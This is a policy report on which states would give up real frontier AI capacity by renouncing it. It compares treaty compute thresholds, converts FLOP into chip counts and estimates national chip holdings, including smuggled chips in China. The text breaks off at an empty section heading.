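# Which states would give up real frontier AI capacity by renouncing it

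## What a renunciation pledge is and when it would matter

A renunciation pledge is a state's binding promise not to develop frontier AI. Some proposals for an international AI regime would require states to make this pledge in order to join. Frontier AI usually means general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability available at the time. It includes the models behind ChatGPT and Google Gemini, but not a program that only reads X-rays, however well it reads them.

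Many states could easily keep the pledge because they have no prospect of building a frontier model, but a few would have to shut down an industry. Even if a state kept the pledge, AI development might not slow, because a company that one state turns away may train the same model in another. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how developers make a model and what they need for it.

### Training, running and the chips they need

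To train a model, a developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Computers feed the network text, code and images, compare its predictions with the real data, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for weeks or months. Training ends with shorter rounds of post-training, which teach the model to follow instructions and work through problems. The result is a file of parameters. Running the model means loading that file onto chips and using it to answer requests. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can do this, so open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, spread easily.

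*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cost of running a model grows with the number of users, while the cost of training it does not. The paper projected about $1.1 billion for the leading training run of 2026, and $5.7 billion for the leading cluster of chips. A state that renounces development gives up training at that scale, but it can still buy, rent or download other people's models and run them.

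Training also takes skilled researchers, data and good methods, which are hard to count. Researchers change employers and countries, most of the data is on the public internet, and a new training method can be emailed abroad. Chips are easier to count because they are physical objects, and an AI chip cost very roughly $30,000 in 2025. The supply chain is also narrow. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a digest of the draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, published in November 2025, Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Frontier training also puts tens of thousands of chips together in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town.

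That makes chips the easiest input to count, but counting them is still not easy, because smugglers move them and a chip's location does not show who is using it. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

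This report mainly uses two units, FLOP and H100-equivalents. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. By 2025, according to an estimate that MIRI cites, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), the first of which was GPT-4. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, and it allows the combined speed of chips of different makes and generations to be given as a single number.

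The amount of training compute a stock of chips can supply depends on how long the chips run. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. If a developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice, 10,000 H100s need about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 1,000 H100s need about 290 days. The conversion is rough because an H100-equivalent measures raw speed but not memory or the links between chips. Ten thousand well-connected chips in one data centre can train a large model much more easily than the same number spread over fifty sites.

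### The narrow and the broad pledge

A renunciation pledge can be narrow or broad. Under a narrow pledge, a state commits that neither its own programmes nor domestically owned companies will develop frontier AI. Under a broad pledge, it also bars anyone, including foreign companies, from training frontier AI on its territory.

A foreign company might build a data centre in some country, fill it with its own chips and train a frontier model there. The host government would own none of it, and the local staff might do little more than maintain the cooling. This would be consistent with a narrow pledge, but the host would break a broad one unless it stopped the training. It would not have to close the data centre, because the company could still run finished models there.

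The broad version keeps the narrow version's rule and adds one about territory. If the pledge covered only territory, a domestic company could rent chips abroad and carry on.

The idea draws on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. MIRI modelled the first article of its draft agreement on the first article of that treaty. A later article amounts to a broad pledge because it bars signatories from carrying out training runs above a set size or permitting them within their jurisdiction.

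### Whether anyone has made such a pledge

As of December 2026, no government appears to have made a renunciation pledge or asked another government for one. Campaigners and legislators have made requests, but most of their requests are for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people in nearly every field. A state could ban superintelligence and still train frontier models for as long as nobody judged them to be superintelligent.

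Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, came fairly close to calling for renunciation in *Statement*. He called on every country to halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, in particular AI that improves itself, but not of all frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 members of both houses of Britain's Parliament asked the prime minister to back a superintelligence ban, and that the government replied that this was not the right approach. Earlier that year Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, had argued in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain should lead an international moratorium.

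A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 would restrict frontier AI itself. Developers would have to stop training any system at or above 10^25 operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently and direct the government to seek agreements with other countries on safety standards, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. It is not law, though Sanders intends to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Even if it passed, the pause would be temporary and domestic, and Congress could repeal it without explaining itself to anyone, whereas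 a pledge is an obligation to other states. President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that he opposed any global regulation that might control or restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

Governments have signed something milder than a renunciation pledge. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint appeal with 22 signatories, among them the leaders of Germany, Canada and Singapore and the foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls for mandatory testing, common standards and a look at creating an international institution. None of the signatories promised to stop building anything. The appeal is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France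 were absent at the launch, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reported. Norway's prime minister compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). However, the appeal contains no promises that inspectors could check in the way that agency's inspectors check states' nuclear promises.

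Talks since then have not moved towards renunciation either. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported on 24 November that the UN Secretary-General wants a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. The next day a UN committee voted 79 to 57 for a draft resolution on the UN's role in AI discussions, which EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) describes as a text about bringing countries together to talk. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but The Straits Times quotes the US Treasury secretary as adding that this had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. Several governments are securing more AI. Ten of them, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates,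 signed a declaration in November to protect AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

So the pledge remains a proposal, and its consequences are a matter of estimate.

### Cost and effect

The cost test asks what a state loses by pledging, compared with what it would otherwise have had. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a state without frontier models of its own must either rely on foreign models, whose suppliers may cut it off or exploit its data, or use them sparingly and fall behind. This is a serious loss, but pledging causes it only for a state that would otherwise have avoided it. A government about to spend two billion dollars on a national model that nobody would have used might even be better off pledging.

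A pledge passes the effect test if it makes frontier development worldwide slower or smaller than it would otherwise be. That depends mostly on whether developers elsewhere would do the same work at about the same time. If they would, the pledge changes little besides where the work is done.

A pledge can pass both tests, only the first, only the second, or neither. Four invented states illustrate these combinations. In these examples, "frontier" means a training run of 10^26 FLOP or more.

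Tarsenia is home to two of the three leading developers and half the world's AI chips. If it renounced frontier AI, it would lose tens of billions in revenue and the military and scientific use of models that no other state has, so it will want a great deal in return. Its pledge would also slow frontier AI development, because the third developer, based elsewhere, could not replace the other two for years.

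Belvora has one developer, whose models trail the leaders by some months. The country's army and hospitals rely on these models because the company answers to Belvoran courts. After a pledge, the company closes its training arm and the army looks for a foreign supplier. The pledge harms Belvora without slowing the leading developers, who may even speed up a little if they hire Belvora's engineers.

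Ysmere is a small state with no AI developer and a lot of hydroelectric power. A foreign company is halfway through building a data centre there for its next frontier training run, and no other site could supply the electricity for two years. Ysmere collects modest taxes from the project and would keep most of them if the data centre only ran finished models. A broad pledge would therefore delay the run and cost Ysmere little revenue. A narrow pledge would achieve nothing because it wouldn't affect the project. Even a broad pledge would achieve nothing if the company had a second site ready.

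In Quillon, a university owns 300 H100-equivalents and no one plans to buy more. The government can sign either version of the pledge immediately. It would give up little and the pledge would be ineffective, yet a list of signatories would show no difference between Quillon's pledge and Tarsenia's.

One can object that the effect test is too hard on states like Quillon, since a pledge may also work by example. Dave Rollo, who wrote the superintelligence ban that the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, passed in November 2026, makes this case for a much smaller jurisdiction. He told Indiana Public Media (*Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere*, 2026) that the ban is not currently enforceable and that fining OpenAI $2,500 a day would not matter. He hopes hundreds of cities will do the same and force higher-level lawmakers to act. States might influence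 one another in the same way. But any slowdown would then come from later decisions by states that have something to stop, and a first signature from a state with nothing to lose is weak evidence that those states would follow. It seems safer to credit a pledge with the development it would itself prevent or delay, and to treat influence on others as a possible extra.

The verdicts also go out of date. Quillon could find cheap power and a foreign investor next year. Several states like Belvora could also pool their chips, as Abecassis and colleagues propose for real mid-sized economies. Each state's pledge would then remove part of a joint project that might have reached the frontier.

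### How to judge a particular state

Judging a real state takes five steps, and the order matters because each one depends on the one before.

The first step is to specify how large a training run the state would be renouncing. The second is to count the chips, with separate figures for those on the state's soil, those its government or companies own, and those its own developers can train on. The third is to look for a developer with the people and the record to turn chips into a frontier model. Without one, a large stock of chips will be used for other purposes or by other people. The fourth step is to estimate what the state would give up, compared with what that developer or host would probably have achieved without the pledge. Estimating the pledge's effect comes last because it requires a view of what everyone else would do.

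Belvora shows how much the result depends on the first two steps. Suppose it has 120,000 H100-equivalents on its soil, but a foreign cloud company owns 90,000 of them and has rented them all to customers abroad. That leaves 30,000 for the Belvoran developer. At 40 per cent of full speed, those chips reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months, so if the line is set there, Belvora has a real programme to give up. If the line is set at 10^27 FLOP, reaching it takes more than two and a half years, by which time the leaders would be well ahead. Belvora could then sign the pledge and keep training the models it trains today. If an analyst mistakenly credits the developer with all 120,000 chips, the larger run appears to take only about eight months, and Belvora looks like a serious contender.

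## Setting the line: how much computing a renounced training run would need

Belvora's case depended on whether the line was set at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. Treaty drafters and lawmakers have proposed lines as low as 10^24, and the number of states with something to renounce varies greatly with the line chosen.

Finished models give a first idea of how much computing a renounced run would need. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of training runs, listed 33 models trained by about the middle of 2025 that had probably taken at least 10^25 FLOP. US and Chinese companies made 30 of them, the French company Mistral made two, and Saudi Arabia's Aramco made one. By that list, four states had a developer that had crossed 10^25 FLOP, and only the United States had one that had crossed 10^26. The number of states above 10^25 could easily be three, because Epoch AI put Aramco's model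 at 1.1 × 10^25 and marked the estimate as low-precision. It also found 22 other models that might have crossed 10^25.

### The lines on offer

The lowest line is in MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval from US and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none. The draft would also ban further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that already exist when the agreement starts. Without that rule, a state could download a large open-weight model and keep improving it.

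Under the draft, each state would also have 120 days to register every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility that inspectors can visit. These clusters could keep running existing models.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set a low line. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that they count as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so their draft would have banned it. Their reasons are that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, that algorithms will improve, and that a halt fails if any capable country stays outside it. They describe their numbers as guesses. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same limits and also describes them as guesses.

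The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and it gives the developer extra duties. EU officials can change the number (Kumar and Manning 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Both laws allow training above their thresholds but require developers to take steps such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, which costs a large company fairly little. A pledge not to train above the same threshold would end that work altogether, so a threshold that is sensible in these laws may be much too low, or too high, for a pledge.

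The other option is a line that moves with the leading models. Kumar and Manning study several versions, including one that covers any run at least a tenth as large as the largest so far. A moving line fits the usual meaning of frontier AI better than a fixed number does. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. That would have put the line at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, between the EU's and California's.

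### From FLOP to chips

To see which states could cross a line, one has to convert it into a number of chips. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 396 trillion useful ones at 40 per cent utilisation, as in the earlier examples. Over a hundred days (8.64 million seconds), one chip supplies about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Dividing each line by this figure gives the number of chips. The prices below cover only the chips and use Scher and colleagues' figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025.

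| Line or run | Training FLOP | H100s needed for 100 days | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, ban on training | 10^24 | 290 | $9 million |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 2,900 | $90 million |
| A tenth of the largest published run, 2025 | 5 × 10^25 | 14,600 | $460 million |
| California | 10^26 | 29,000 | $900 million |
| Largest published run, September 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 146,000 | $4.6 billion |
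| Largest run, 2026 (extrapolation) | 2.5 × 10^27 | 730,000 | $23 billion |

The last row is an extrapolation rather than an actual training run. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's research summary gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold, which would put the 2026 figure between 2 × 10^27 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

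The hardware for such a run exists. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, about twice what the extrapolated run needs. It is unclear whether anyone has done a training run that large. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in July 2026, but companies publish so little that larger, newer runs may be missing because outsiders could not estimate them. *Model Size Scaling in 2023–2031*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, puts a leading 2026 model at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, about half the extrapolated figure. The extrapolated figure of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP seems plausible, but it could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

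The conversion also depends on its assumptions. Scher and colleagues at MIRI assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit, and 50 per cent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Under those assumptions, 16 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in two years, compared with five years under the table's more cautious ones. Using the MIRI assumptions would lower every chip count in the table by about 60 per cent, so 29,000 H100s would become about 12,000.

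A smaller problem is that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* compares chips by 8-bit speed, while the table uses 16-bit speed. This makes little difference for recent Nvidia chips, but a chip with no fast 8-bit mode counts as fewer H100s on Epoch AI's measure.

### Which clusters would cross

Germany's JUPITER supercomputer is a useful test because its size is public. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists it as having 23,536 GH200 chips, each with about the same 16-bit speed as an H100. In 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, JUPITER could supply about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about eight times the EU line and a little below California's. It would pass the MIRI line in about 30 hours.

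If the line is set at 10^24 or 10^25, Germany has a machine, JUPITER, that could carry out a forbidden training run. At 10^26 it appears not to, but small changes in the assumptions reverse that result. JUPITER would reach 10^26 if the run lasted 124 days instead of 100, or if the operators got 50 per cent utilisation. Adding 8-bit arithmetic to either change would bring it to about twice the California line. A negotiator could therefore put Germany on either side of the line by choosing the assumptions. In practice, scientists share JUPITER, and giving one model the whole machine for four months would shut out all other users.

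The same calculation works for other clusters on Air Street Press's list, which runs to July 2026. Many use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each equal to about 2.3 H100s by Nvidia's published 16-bit speeds. Mistral's 13,800 chips in France could supply about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, just over the California line. SoftBank in Japan and Naver in South Korea each have a cluster of 4,000 chips that could supply about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. E2E Networks in India has 1,024 chips, enough for about 8 × 10^24.

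All five of these countries therefore have a single cluster that could cross the MIRI line in 100 days. Four have one that could cross the EU line, and only France has one that could cross California's. None has one that could reach 2.5 × 10^26, a tenth of the extrapolated largest run of 2026. These figures are for individual clusters, not national totals, and they don't show that anyone plans a run.

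The MIRI line would affect much smaller states too. Quillon, the invented state whose university owns 300 H100-equivalents, could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 98 days. It would have capacity to renounce at that line, though few people would call that capacity frontier AI.

### What the calculation leaves out

The table gives the chips needed for one successful run. A company that wants to stay near the frontier needs many more, mostly because it has to run experiments to decide what to train. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's total compute went to serving users. The figures are for different years, but together they suggest that final runs get less than a quarter of the chips. A company that worked like OpenAI would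 need more than 117,000 H100s to make a model of 10^26 FLOP, rather than 29,000.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 (range 1.25 million to 2.2 million). That is about twelve times what the largest published training run needs.

A national programme could manage with less, because it could copy published methods instead of running its own experiments and would not have a billion users to serve. The figure of 29,000 is about right for judging whether a state could break its pledge, since one run is enough to break it, but the larger number is closer for judging whether the state could keep up with the leaders if it didn't pledge.

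Reinforcement learning also complicates the count. In this stage the model attempts many tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Generating the attempts takes a lot of computing, so an estimate based only on the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on will be too low. The MIRI draft and the California law both include reinforcement learning in the count, but an inspector would still have to establish how much of it took place.

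Some abilities come from the computing a model uses to answer questions, not from its training compute. Epoch AI could not infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores because these models use extra computing to reason at length before answering. A state could train a model below the line and then improve its results by letting it work longer on each question. This also takes chips, but a limit on training would not cover it.

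Finally, the calculation treats each cluster separately, but developers may spread one run over several. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that on current trends the leading machine of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of power, and they expect companies to respond by dividing training among several sites. Germany has a second large cluster, Deutsche Telekom's 10,000 Blackwell chips in Munich. If someone could link it to JUPITER without losing much speed, the pair could supply about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, enough to put Germany above the California line. The MIRI draft tries to address this by counting chips as one cluster if their owners network them to work together. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that developers might still learn to train dangerous models across many small clusters that are each legal.

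### A fixed line covers more states each year

A line set at 10^25 today will mean something different in five years, first because chips are getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. If that continues, the $90 million worth of chips behind a 10^25 run will cost about $27 million after three years. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing even faster, about 2.5-fold a year, and some of those chips will go to states that have few now.

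Forecasts of model numbers support the same conclusion. Kumar and Manning expect 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306, up from 23 at the end of 2024. For 10^26 FLOP, they expect 81, with an interval of 45 to 148. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and a range of 10 to 80 across its alternative scenarios.

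These are counts of models, though, and the number of states will grow more slowly, because one US company can release ten models over the line without adding a state. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* found that in August 2026 the United States and China still accounted for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models. The database favours well-known models, and Poleg's count leaves out models without a compute estimate, so the count may miss some smaller national efforts.

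Better algorithms improve the model produced by a run at the line of 10^25 operations, though they do not make it easier to carry out a run that large. A run that would have produced a mediocre model in 2025 may produce a useful one in 2028, so more states will lose something of value by giving it up. Better algorithms also improve models trained below the line. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model needs less compute than the line allows, governments will have to lower the line, and a lower line covers more states.

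The compute needed for a given performance falls over time, but how fast is quite uncertain. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of 231 language models found that it halved every 8.4 months, as summarised in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives twofold to sixfold. Later work by Ho and colleagues put the rate at about sixfold, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), they compared individual models directly and got anything from twofold to 400-fold, but warned that this method was unreliable. Barnett cites a range from threefold to sixtyfold.

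This evidence seems to support a rate of about threefold a year, though twofold and sixfold are also reasonable. At threefold, it would take about 25 months for a run of 10^24 FLOP to match what a run of 10^25 can do today. It would take 15 months at sixfold and 40 at twofold. To keep the MIRI line at the same level of ability for two years at the threefold rate, its administrators would have to lower it to about 10^23 FLOP, which about 30 H100s could reach in 100 days. Scher and colleagues want to restrict AI research largely for this reason, and their draft lets a technical body change the limits quickly.

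States would not benefit equally from these gains. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differ by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they need for the same ability, partly because the best methods are proprietary. The gains also seem to depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates that ten years of progress may have made runs of 10^16 FLOP only about 20 times more efficient, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for the field as a whole. Runs that small are far below any line considered here, but the result is a reason not to assume that a modest national programme would improve as fast as the leaders.

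### A moving line covers fewer

If the line is set at a tenth of the largest run, a state's computing power has to grow as fast as the leaders' for the state to remain affected. JUPITER's 8 × 10^25 FLOP was above the 2025 line of 5 × 10^25 but well below the extrapolated 2026 line of 2.5 × 10^26. Even if a state's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, in step with world chip sales, it would halve each year relative to a frontier growing fivefold.

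Kumar and Manning's forecast is compatible with a shrinking number of states if the same few countries produce the models. They expect a steady 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, although their intervals stretch from 6 to 35. They assume that more developers will start training at the largest scale, but they do not forecast where those developers will be.

Growth in frontier training compute may also slow. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, part of that growth comes from longer training runs, whose length has been increasing by a factor of about 1.4 a year. On that trend, runs will last a full year by about 2029, with a range of 2026 to 2036, and Epoch AI thinks runs longer than a year are unlikely. Developers would then have to add chips faster to keep up the fivefold pace. If they couldn't, the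 line would rise more slowly and fewer states would drop below it.

States that remain above the line also give up less if it moves. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, a state that stays just under a tenth of its size can use today's leading amount of compute in about 17 months. A moving line therefore only delays training runs of that size, whereas a fixed line rules them out for as long as the pledge lasts.

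This line is hard to apply in practice because it depends on the size of the largest training run, which developers mostly keep secret. Epoch AI has a method for inferring compute from test scores, but its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose training compute was known. An error of that size in 2026 could move the line from 2.5 × 10^26 to about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly what Mistral's cluster can supply in 100 days. If the leading developers themselves stopped frontier training, the line would also stop moving while chips got cheaper and algorithms improved.

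## Counting a state's chips: location, ownership and use

Once the threshold is set, the next step is to count the chips that could meet it. A state's compute can be counted by location (hosted), by ownership (owned) and by what its own developers can train on (usable). These counts can differ widely. Belvora's developer, for example, could use only a quarter of the chips in the country.

A broad pledge's rule about territory could affect at most the state's hosted compute. Usable compute shows how large a model the state's own developers could train, and therefore what they would give up. It equals owned compute, minus the chips that domestic owners rent to foreigners, plus the chips that domestic developers rent from foreigners. The public data are best on location and ownership and worst on use.

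Ownership and location also differ in the rest of the AI industry. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link companies based in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but activity in Switzerland accounts for only one. In Vietnam, local firms hold one position, while the country hosts four. They warn that neither kind of link establishes government control.

### Lists of known clusters

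The most direct way to count hosted chips is to list every reported large cluster. Epoch AI's list records each cluster's chips, country, owner, status and sources. As of May 2025, Epoch AI put about three-quarters of the listed computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Britain, Germany and Japan, once prominent in supercomputing, now play marginal roles, according to Pilz and colleagues.

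A list like this omits unreported clusters. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's infrastructure is opaque. The list also lacks many American clusters, so China's true share may not be above 15 per cent. Air Street Press points out that national supercomputers publish exact chip counts, while private fleets are much larger and outsiders have to estimate them. A cluster list therefore probably overstates the relative capacity of a country like Germany, whose best-known machine is public.

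Counting buildings is even cruder because it ignores their computing capacity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia and Colossus 2 in Memphis would each count as one building, but the Horinger centre has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

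### Customs records

Most AI chips cross a border on the way to their data centre, so customs records can be used as a second way to count the chips a state hosts. In October 2026 Epoch AI combined these records with data on domestic production and estimated that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share has risen from 60–63 per cent a year in 2022–2024 to about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data.

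That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. Epoch AI's summary does not divide this remainder by country, but the total still limits what any middle power can have. A state that received a quarter of it would hold about 4.5 per cent of the compute supplied since 2022.

Customs data need a lot of adjustment before they can be used to study AI. The Federal Reserve notes that a substantial share of the goods in the World Trade Organization's category of AI-related products, which has roughly 100 product lines, have nothing to do with AI. Unadjusted figures also misstate where chips end up. In 2023 the United States reported chip imports of only $40 billion, or 3 per cent of the world's, although the size of its economy suggests that it uses about a quarter of all chips (AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* examines the discrepancy). One reason is that many chips arrive already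 inside servers and phones. Hong Kong was the largest importer of processors that year, according to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, because traders re-export so many of them.

Smuggling adds errors that no adjustment fully removes. In late 2025 the Taiwanese firm Gigabyte legally shipped a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips to a buyer in Malaysia, and the rack later turned up in a Shanghai data centre, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The export papers would still place those chips in Malaysia. The importing and exporting countries' records sometimes differ. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

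The Malaysian government can't settle the matter either. Its trade minister told Parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* in The Straits Times.

### Ownership records

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips by taking the number that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have made or sold and dividing them among buyers, using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. It estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies that the total was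 about 20 million.

These figures assign chips to the company's home country, wherever the chips are. They count a Google data centre in Finland as American, which is correct when assessing a narrow pledge by the United States but not a broad pledge by Finland.

Ownership records also do not show who trains models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) reports that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. This matters little for the United States, since these developers and their suppliers are all American, but it matters a great deal for a country whose main developer rents from a foreign cloud company.

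The estimates also go out of date quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, the US firm Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equal to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is a tenth of the world's total at the end of 2025.

### Why China's share ranges from 5 to 15 per cent

The various counts agree quite well on the United States. They differ by a factor of three on China.

| What is counted | Date | China's share |
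|---|---|---|
| Listed clusters on Chinese soil | May 2025 | 15% |
| Imports plus domestic production | 2022 to mid-2026 | about 10% |
| Chips owned by Chinese companies, in H100-equivalents | end of 2025 | just over 5% |
| The same, with smuggled chips added | end of 2025 | about 8% |
| Electrical capacity of Chinese AI compute | 2026 | 11.5% |

Estimates vary partly because they use different units. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, an appendix to a scenario about Europe's future in AI, gives China about 5 per cent of world compute in H100-equivalents but 11.5 per cent in gigawatts, because Chinese chips do less computing per watt. The two percentages imply that a watt in China yields only about 40 per cent as much computing as a watt elsewhere. Gigawatts are therefore useful for planning power grids, but H100-equivalents are the right unit for applying a threshold set in FLOP.

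Counting chips also overstates China's capacity. China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips between 2022 and mid-2026 but under 10 per cent of the computing power, according to figures relayed by Banyan Hill. Counting in H100-equivalents may still overstate China's capacity, because that measure uses a chip's rated speed. On that measure, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, but Epoch AI cautions that the ratings may not match real performance.

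The ownership data, however, leave out smuggled chips and so understate China's share. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country. The 90 per cent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding 660,000, about 3 per cent of the world's stock, would raise China's share from about 5 to about 8 per cent. The ends of the interval would put it at roughly 6.5 or 12.5 per cent.

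Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then find a buyer in China, so Epoch AI reached this number by estimating smuggling at both points. For the first estimate, it added up the chips reported missing in indictments and news reports, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted that total for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled it up for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the volume each one probably handles and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the market, which gave about 700,000.

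The two results are close, but the first depends heavily on a guess about the share of smuggling that becomes known (a central value of 25 per cent, with anything from 10 to 80 considered possible). It also depends on two cases that make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. One is a US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro. The other is a gap of about 50,000 chips between what Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported and what Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that traces illicit trade, examined six months of government records and judged that its own tally of diverted chips almost certainly understated the total. China's share of hosted compute was probably near 8 per cent at the end of 2025, and a figure of 5 per cent needs a note that it excludes smuggled chips.

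### Chips used from another country

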